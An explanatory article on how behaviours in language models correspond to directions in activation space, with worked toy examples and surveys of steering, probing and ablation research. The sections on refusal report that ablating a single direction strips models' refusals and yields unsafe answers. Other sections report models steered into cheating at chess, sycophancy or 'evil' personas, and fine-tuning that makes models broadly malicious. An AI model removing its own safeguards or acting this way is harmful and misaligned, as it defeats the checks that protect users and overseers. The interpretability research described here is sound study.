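# Behaviours as Single Directions in a Language Model's Activation Space

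## What is a direction in activation space, and what is being claimed?

A large language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Between layers, the model's state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat that list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and many have found that moving the point in a single direction changes the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request or flatters the user. This work builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

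### The residual stream

The running list of numbers owes its usual name, the residual stream, to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, begins by looking up a starting vector for each token. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. After layer ℓ the state is therefore a plain sum:

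h = starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Because layers only ever add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative.

Activation space is the space of all values h can take at a given layer, and d is its number of dimensions. No single coordinate in this space is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, in the same way without changing the model's behaviour. (They set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the input of each layer.) So it makes little sense to ask what the 1,207th number in h means, and more sense to ask what a direction means, since a direction rotates along with everything else.

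A direction here is a vector v of length 1. It does not specify how far to shift activations along v or at which layer, so two experiments on the same v can differ in both.

The dot product h·v multiplies the vectors h and v entry by entry and adds up the results. When v has length 1, the dot product is the component of h along v, or how far h extends in that direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

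### An example in three dimensions

This example uses a toy model with d = 3, and the behaviour is asking the user a clarifying question instead of answering. On two prompts where the model asks, the activations are (4, 3, 1) and (2, 5, 1). On two prompts where it answers, they are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). The averages of the two groups are (3, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The difference in means is the first average minus the second, which is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third coordinate of v is 0 because the activations had the same third coordinate on all four prompts.

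Along v, the two "asking" activations have components of 4.8 and 5.2, and the two "answering" ones 0.6 and −0.6, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two groups. A rule that compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold is called a linear probe. Researchers usually fit the weights by logistic regression, which picks the weights that best separate the groups, whereas the difference in means joins the groups' centres. The two methods can return quite different directions from the same data.

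Suppose a new prompt produces h = (2, 1, 2). Its component along v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is on the answering side of the threshold. There are two standard ways to intervene on h.

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the size and sign of the change. With α = 5, the activation becomes (5, 5, 2), and its component along v rises from 2 to 7.

Ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component of h along v. Here that means subtracting 2v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). Steering adds the same amount of v to every activation, whereas ablation subtracts only the component already present, so it doesn't change an activation that has no component along v.

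The cosine similarity between v and a second direction, w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Ablating v reduces the component of h along w from 2.2 to 1.24. This decrease of 0.96 is the amount removed along v, 2, times the cosine, 0.48. If w were perpendicular to v, the component along w would not change. Cosine similarity therefore measures exactly how much an edit along one direction changes the component along another, but only at the layer where the edit is made. Later layers are not linear, so this calculation can't predict how they will transform the altered vector.

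### The same steps in a real model

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied all of these tools to the behaviour in the toy example, using Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and d = 8,192. The prompts were requests for something mildly off in an ordinary situation, such as the wrong tone for a message. The model asked for clarification on 42 of 100 prompts and gave some other response, nearly always an answer, on the other 58.

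The first step was to train a probe with 8,192 weights on only 100 examples. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so only its accuracy on unseen prompts is informative. That accuracy was 0.87 at the best layer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Part of this success came from differences between the prompts. An identical probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the responses, still reached 0.72, because some prompts were more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents that. As Jalal-Kamali notes, a probe shows that information is present but not whether it drives the behaviour.

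The steering vector was a difference in means at layer 40, computed from half of the prompts and tested on the other half. Without steering, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of the test prompts. The rate was 86% at α = +12 and zero at α = −12, and it rose with α in between. The abstract describes this as driving the behaviour "from 0% to 86%", which is true of the full range of α, but the increase over the unsteered model is from 40% to 86%. Activations at that layer have a median length of about 12, so the vector added at either extreme was large, about as long as a typical activation.

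Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali removed the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back in if it is removed only once. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 in 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the roles of the two halves of the data were swapped. Ablating a random direction instead changed the wording of most responses but left the counts at 19 and 23, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect. The few clarifying questions that remained suggest that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

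### How large is a large cosine?

Each half of the data in that experiment produced a direction, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.82. To judge that number, we need to know what cosine to expect by chance, and intuitions from two or three dimensions are badly misleading here.

The answer has a short derivation, which *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out. Take two random unit vectors. Rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is now just the first coordinate of the second vector. Its d coordinates, squared, add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of

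1/√d

For d = 4,096 this standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a cosine of that size means the directions are within one degree of perpendicular. For d = 8,192 it is 0.011. In three dimensions it is 0.58, so the cosine of 0.48 in the toy example could easily arise by chance, but in a model with d = 4,096 the same cosine would be about 30 standard deviations from zero. On this basis, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, treat cosines above 0.05 as well outside the range expected by chance.

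By that standard, a cosine similarity of 0.82 is more than seventy standard deviations out, so the two directions are far too close for coincidence. They are still some way from identical, because the angle between them is 35° and about a third of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

A cosine near zero, by contrast, is weak evidence of structure, because almost any two directions picked at random will have one. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers had taken the near-perpendicularity of unrelated concepts as a sign of meaningful structure, and that others weakened this evidence by pointing out that random concepts can be nearly perpendicular too.

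The 1/√d comparison applies to directions, such as differences in means, and not to raw activations, which tend to crowd into a narrow cone. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of UniAR, one of the models it studies, two random text activations have an average cosine of 0.75. A difference in means cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Even for directions, 1/√d is a lenient test, because a cosine above it may still reflect only the general shape of the data. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes random directions of this kind as a purely geometric baseline that preserves only scale, and compares them with stricter baselines: random directions confined to the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most, and differences computed after randomly flipping which example in each pair counts as positive.

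### The claim in three parts

With these tools the claim can have a precise form. Call a measure passive if one can compute it from recorded activations without altering the model. Probe accuracy is passive, and so is the distance between two groups of examples along a direction. The claim is then:

1. A behaviour that one can describe in a sentence corresponds, to a useful approximation, to one direction in activation space.
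2. The same space contains other directions that look the same on passive measures and act differently when someone steers along them or ablates them.
3. Only intervention separates such directions.

Matt Suiche (August 2026), in *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, called a behaviour of this one-sentence kind "one direction among five thousand".

The line after the phrase wrongly describes a second direction, alike on every metric but different in effect, as "four degrees away". The reported cosine between the two directions is 0.077, which corresponds to an angle of 85.6°. They are about four degrees short of a right angle, as the body of the post correctly says. Two directions four degrees apart would have a cosine of 0.998.

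The slip matters because the two versions would call for different explanations. Suppose someone pushes an activation 12 units along one direction or 12 units along the other. If the directions were four degrees apart, the end points would be less than one unit apart, and a model would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to behave quite differently at the two. At 85.6°, the end points are about 16 units apart, so different behaviour is unsurprising. With d at about five thousand, a cosine of 0.077 is about five times the typical random value, so the two directions do share something, but over 99% of the squared length of each lies outside the other. The directions were alike in their summary measures, which score each direction on its own, and not in angle, so an explanation has to account for why those scores failed to distinguish them.

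Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. For example, "the clarification direction" is shorthand for a direction Jalal-Kamali found at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, for 100 prompts, with a majority vote of a panel of models determining what counted as a clarifying question. Whether the same direction would work on other prompts has to be tested separately. The claim is also narrower than the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all concepts are directions. A single direction could be effective for controlling a behaviour even if the model stores many other things quite differently.

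The third part is the boldest. Examples are enough to support the first two, but the third rules out any passive measure that reliably picks out the right direction in advance, so a single such statistic would refute it. It also requires separating two easily confused questions, which *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does explicitly. The paper uses cosine similarity to measure how well two behaviour directions align, and intervention to measure whether steering one behaviour changes the other.

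### Two puzzles

The expectation that similar directions will have similar effects can fail in two ways, which have different causes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) identifies this expectation as the basis for the cosine checks common in earlier work.

One puzzle is that different directions can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues planted hints at wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and steered three models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. They built some vectors from differences in means and others by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until the steered model favoured the desired text. Cosines between vectors from the two families never exceeded 0.04 in size, about what random directions would give, yet the vectors had comparable effects. On one set of questions, MMLU, all four construction methods raised the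 share of responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points in the largest model. The cosines come from a different set, GPQA, where difference in means raised that share by only 6 points, give or take 9, in the same model, which weakens this evidence a little. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found that seven ways of phrasing the training prompts produced clearly distinct directions for the same behaviour, which steered about equally well overall.

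Perpendicular directions can produce the same behaviour. If the toy model's tendency to ask a question depends on the sum of the first two coordinates, a push along (1, 0, 0) raises it by the same amount as an equal push along (0, 1, 0), even though the two directions are perpendicular. A behaviour is a coarse summary of several thousand numbers, so many different changes to those numbers can lead to it.

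The other puzzle is that directions which look alike on passive measures can have different effects. Consider a version of the toy model in which the tendency depends only on the first coordinate, but both coordinates are higher, by the same amount and with the same spread, whenever the model asks a question. A probe on either coordinate scores equally well, but only steering along the first changes the behaviour. The recorded activations show which coordinates correlate with the behaviour, but not which ones the later layers use.

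Real models show the same gap between reading and control. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several ways of extracting a direction for tool use, meaning calls to outside programs, in Llama-3.1-70B. It found that the direction that best separated the recorded activations was not the one that most strongly changed the model's behaviour. Quite different directions can also separate the activations well. In the clarifying-question experiment, Jalal-Kamali also tried a regularised regression, which distinguished unseen prompts about as well as the difference in means did. But the regression directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.29 with each other, against 0.82 for the difference in means.

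## Why would a network put a behaviour on one direction?

A difference in means is always a single vector, whatever the network is doing, so finding one is no evidence that the network stores anything as a single direction. There are theoretical reasons to expect networks to use directions, but they apply much better to single concepts than to behaviours.

### Room for more features than dimensions

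Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, which means taking its dot product with many vectors. So if a feature (any property of the text that the network represents) lies along a direction, the next layer can read it with a single dot product. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to favour linear representations.

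At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. In a language model d is typically a few thousand, and the model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit in the extra features by superposition, which means storing them on directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. It stored more than two when each feature was usually zero. This worked only with a ReLU at the output, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so can filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize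 to real networks".

How much room is there? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short argument. Build each direction by setting every coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. For any two of them, the chance that the cosine exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Since m directions form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair at all exceeds μ is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of signs must avoid every such pair. So there is room for at least

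m = exp(dμ²/4)

directions, which grows exponentially with d. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, m is about 28,000. Doubling d squares that number, to about 780 million. Keeping d at 4,096 but allowing cosines up to 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

The network can use this room only if few features are active at once, because interference adds up. A dot product with one feature's direction also picks up every other active feature, multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. With μ = 0.1, ten other features at full strength could produce an error as large as the signal. To keep the error below ε with k active features, μ must be about ε/k, and the formula then requires d to be about 4k²·ln(m)/ε². Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better if the network must read features with dot products. With non-linear decoding,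 d needs to grow only in proportion to k.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector a feature adds to the activations from the vector used to read it back. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These vectors are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.6, but the dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". One would therefore add (1, 0) to steer towards cats, but use (1, −0.75) to detect them. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular, although not if both must have lengths close to 1.

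Features in real models are less evenly spread than random directions would be. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B. Three dimensions accounted for over a third of the variance among the axes, compared with the roughly 9% they would have accounted for if the axes had been perpendicular. When the researchers steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of that word also shifted on other axes, and the shift tended to be larger on axes that had a larger cosine with the steered one.

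A model may have room for features without having any. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if each activation is a sum of a few features, and the combinations are sufficiently varied, then the decomposition is essentially unique. Any smaller set of directions that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many at a time for some inputs. Their theory predicts that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find the same common features. In two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger ones, the largest of which had 131,072. This is decent evidence that those models have stable features, but the theory does not imply that a behaviour would be one of them.

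### What the last layer can explain

"Linear representation" can mean at least three things, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) sets out to connect. In the subspace version, changing a concept always moves the representation in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

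At the last layer the connection takes only a little algebra. The model has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)), where h is the final activation. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

h·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all such male–female differences point the same way, their shared direction is a probe for gender. Adding a vector u to h changes the log odds by u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). A good steering vector for gender should therefore have a positive dot product with that difference and a zero one with the differences for other concepts, such as English versus French. As in the cat example, the steering vector is generally not the same as the probe.

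Park and colleagues make the two coincide by changing how one measures angles. Training does not settle this. One can transform all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A, and the activations by the inverse of its transpose, and every probability stays the same. Cosines survive this if A is a rotation, but usually not otherwise. So Park and colleagues look for an inner product (a generalised dot product) under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They use

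⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. This relies on the assumption that knowing the gender of a randomly chosen word reveals little about its language. Even then, their theorem leaves d numbers undetermined, and they set all of them to 1 without claiming a principle for it.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For all except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between word pairs lined up clearly better than differences between random words. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence because it turns up practically everywhere, an objection raised in the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Using C⁻¹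 this way amounts to whitening the data (removing correlations between coordinates), and Lee and colleagues note that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that the "linear representation hypothesis" is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another. Their reason is that steering vectors and probe weights, though both lists of d numbers, transform differently under a change of coordinates.

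None of this explains why training would make the word differences parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language, in which a text expresses a set of yes-or-no concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word refers to a royal, but not whether that person is male or female.

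Now suppose that a context does settle the gender as female, so every male word should have probability zero. Softmax, the exponential formula above, never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the log odds, and differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) keep growing. The optimisation problem is the same for every male–female pair, with the same context vectors, so gradient descent turns every difference towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. The random starting points matter less as the vectors grow, and in the limit the cosine between any two differences is 1.

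The proof covers only a subproblem, in which each context determines one concept. Still, when Jiang and colleagues trained on the full problem in simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were about 0.97 or higher. The alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, but it appeared where the theory predicts. The difference between French and Spanish contexts matched the difference between French and Spanish words better than it matched unrelated concepts.

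Both proofs rely on the formula exp(h·γ(y)), which holds only at the last layer, where the model takes the dot product of the activation and the word vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that citing the proofs to support claims about earlier layers goes beyond what they establish. This makes the proofs less relevant to work on behaviours, because steering tends to work best in the middle of the network. Jalal-Kamali's clarification vector, for example, came from layer 40 of 80. Lee and colleagues' survey also found non-linear representations most often at the last layer, where the theory favours linear ones. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

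### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

A better argument for behaviours comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. A cheap and common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction to them. In the simplest case a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

Wx + (a·x)b

where a and b are learned vectors. The correction always lies along b, and only its size depends on the input x. Because activations crowd into a narrow cone, a·x may be similar for most inputs. Fine-tuning then does roughly what steering does, which is to add the same vector every time.

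Wang and colleagues (2025) studied several out-of-context reasoning tasks, in which a model has to apply what it learned in fine-tuning to questions of a different kind. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they found the LoRA correction behaved like one constant vector, and that a vector trained from scratch could reproduce the behaviour.

The idea also helps to explain subliminal learning. A "teacher" model given the instruction "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, researchers filter out anything related to cats, and a "student" copy of the same model trains on what is left. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that this vector also slightly changes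 the numbers the teacher writes. The student can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

They measured the teacher's vector as the average change in activations due to the instruction, and the student's as the average change due to fine-tuning. The cosine between the two rose steadily during training, but stayed around 0.1 for students trained on ordinary numbers. Ablating the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait, so a good part of the effect lay outside that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, animals that were easy to steer towards also tended to transfer well (a correlation of 0.75 over 16 animals), and the four that steering could not induce did not transfer at all.

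Whether fine-tuning installs such a vector depends on the method, however. In three models, subliminal learning failed when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also failed with plain gradient descent, even though the students fitted the numbers about as well. The learning signal along the teacher's vector was consistent but small, and a few parameters with very large gradients drowned it out unless the optimiser rescaled each parameter's updates, as the popular optimiser Adam does. (Another group reports success with plain gradient descent after tuning, which Blank and colleagues could not replicate.)

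Dubiński and colleagues looked for traits too complicated for one vector. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network from four whole numbers. A student model picked up part of this skill from unrelated text, and its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the outputs. A steering vector optimised directly for the task did about as well, at 39%. But when they shifted every input by one half, to values between those in training, the student still explained 29% and the vector only 11%. Letter counting gave a similar result. On counts higher than any in training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the vector was never right.

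Both tasks are skills, where the right answer depends on the details of the input. A constant vector is better suited to changing what a model tends to do with abilities it already has. In the same paper, for example, a single vector made Qwen3.6-27B cheat in nearly every game against a chess engine. Other researchers have also linked directions to emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious.

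### Is a behaviour a feature?

The counting argument takes the list of features as given. The proofs about the last layer concern differences between words, and refusing a request is not a difference between two words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. Such concepts are still very different from refusal, and the theory covers only the last layer.

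The results on fine-tuning do concern behaviours, but one effective vector does not imply one feature. Suppose that activations are sums of features, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, and that refusing involves several of them, such as recognising a dangerous topic and adopting an apologetic tone. The difference in means between refusals and answers is then

Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + …

where Δ₁ is the average change in z₁, and so on. However many features contribute, the sum is one vector. Steering along it changes all of them at once, in fixed proportions, and may well produce a refusal. The same goes for a vector that fine-tuning installs, since training rewards only the total effect.

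It is also unclear what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues report that Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Circular representations of the days of the week contradict the strong form. The weak form is very hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as one of the features it doesn't cover.

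How researchers define a feature can affect how well a linear probe detects it. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. Researchers have even more freedom in defining behaviours, since they can distinguish a refusal from a cautious answer in many ways.

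Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who test features one at a time to specify the model, layer, data and permitted error in advance. "Refusal is a direction" is too vague to fail such a test. A testable claim would be that ablating a particular vector at layer 15 of a particular model will cut refusals on a given set of prompts to below 10%.

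## Which behaviours can be changed through a single direction?

### Refusal

Chat models learn during fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether one direction controls this behaviour in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), describes how they first looked for the individual components responsible for refusal, but found only a rough outline and learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature and the model refuses when that feature is present. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests too.

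Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. This can be done at any layer, so it gives many candidate vectors. They tested the candidates by intervening on the model with each one on a separate set of requests, and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively while otherwise changing the model little.

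Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. As predicted, ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests that they normally answer. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Since an answer can lack such phrases and still be harmless, they also used a separate model to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

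Ablating the direction had little effect on general ability. Llama-3 70B fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence interval of its original scores. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, declined consistently. Llama-3 70B fell from 61.8% to 59.5% on this test, and Yi 34B from 55.4% to 51.9%. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

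What the direction represents is less clear. It came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, so it could stand for harm or danger, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the refusals they induced fit this reading because the model described a safe activity as dangerous.

The earlier post also offers what it calls "strong evidence" that refusal occupies a single dimension. Harmful and harmless requests separate along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and in later layers this component coincides with the difference in means. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If two groups of equal size have means that differ by Δ, the covariance of the combined data is

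(average covariance within the groups) + ¼ΔΔᵀ

When the groups are far apart, the second term dominates, so the first principal component points along Δ. The same would happen with any two very different sets of prompts, even if no behaviour depended on the difference between them.

### Three claims about a direction

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Passing both tests does not by itself establish that the direction is the model's own variable, meaning that earlier layers write the relevant information along it and later layers read it from there.

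A direction can pass both tests without being the variable the model uses. Suppose a toy model with two dimensions refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ is above 3, and a typical harmful request produces the activation (2, 2). Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which lowers the sum to 2, so the model answers. Adding 4 units of (1, 0) to a harmless request at (0, 0) raises the sum to 4, so the model refuses. The direction (1, 0) is necessary and sufficient for refusal by these tests, but so is the perpendicular direction (0, 1). The model uses the sum, whose direction is 45° from both.

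A direction can also be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. If the toy model refused whenever either coordinate was above 1, adding enough of (1, 0) would always make it refuse, but ablating (1, 0) would leave the second coordinate at 2, so the model would still refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, so refusal may involve more than one variable.

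### Traits described in a sentence

Arditi and colleagues chose their behaviour first and designed a dataset for it. A closer test of the claim about one-sentence behaviours would start from a one-sentence description of the behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a method called persona vectors that nearly does this, and several later papers describe or reuse it.

The first step is to turn a trait into instructions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a language model receives the name of a trait, such as "playful", and writes a one-sentence description, a scoring guide and five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.

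Next, the model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the original protocol of 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives the cut-off as 50 for both scores. Activations are averaged over the tokens of each answer, and the persona vector is the mean for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that show its opposite.

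Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarise the vectors as useful for steering, monitoring changes during fine-tuning and filtering out unsafe training data. The method is easy to extend to new traits because a language model writes the instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits.

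In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested steering on 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if its average score was below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points at the greatest steering strength. By this standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering changed exaggerated or undesirable styles most, including hyperbole in both models, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

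Most of the remaining traits were ones the models already showed, such as patience and resourcefulness. Zeng and colleagues call these traits "natural" and found 24 in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b. They are weak counterexamples to the single-direction claim, because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can't rise by 10 points, however well a direction controls it. Subtracting the vector to see whether the trait disappears would be an informative test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

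That leaves only a few real failures. One trait in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b were neither common to begin with nor easy to increase. For "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, the method produced no vector because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b did induce the trait in the original, although very unevenly across answers, so an effective direction existed but the method failed to find it.

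This case also reveals a selection effect, because the method can extract a vector only for a trait that the model will display when told to. Its success rate is therefore no evidence about behaviours that prompting can't produce. Even when the method works, the instructions change more than the trait. An answer written under the instruction to be evil will differ from a kind one in vocabulary and subject matter as well as in malice, and the difference in means includes all of this.

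Zeng and colleagues ran no controls with random vectors, and they used one of the two models they tested as the judge. So their counts are better evidence of which traits respond to steering than of how specific each vector is. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used random and shuffled controls but tested fewer traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. After only 0.22% of pretraining, they found effective vectors for every trait except humour, which had barely emerged by the end.

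Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, so the later training that turned OLMo-3 into an assistant did not create these directions from scratch. But the cosine similarity between an early vector and its counterpart from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. This means about 9% of either vector's squared length lies along the other, which makes it doubtful that either is the only direction for the trait.

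### Misalignment learned by accident

Persona vectors come from models that are following an instruction to behave in a certain way, whereas in emergent misalignment nobody asked for the behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

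Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, then asked whether models with different fine-tuning had learned the same thing. They computed a difference-in-means direction for misaligned behaviour in each model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that interventions with a direction from one model also suppressed misbehaviour in others.

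Comparisons like these require fine-tuned versions of the same original model, because unrelated models do not share coordinates. For such models, the result suggests that the direction represents misbehaviour in general, since we would not expect a direction that encoded only bad medical advice to reduce bad financial advice.

But the agreement depends on the training data. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice and receiving it. Li and colleagues added datasets in other formats and compared the resulting directions at every layer of two models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as computer code.

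Of the answers from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% were both misaligned and coherent. Ablating the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Ablating a universal misalignment direction would have lowered it. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so ablating one barely changes the component along the other at the same layer, and the increase must have come from some other effect on later layers. The comparison did not include a random direction, so it is hard to say what that effect was, and perhaps other ablations would also have made this model worse.

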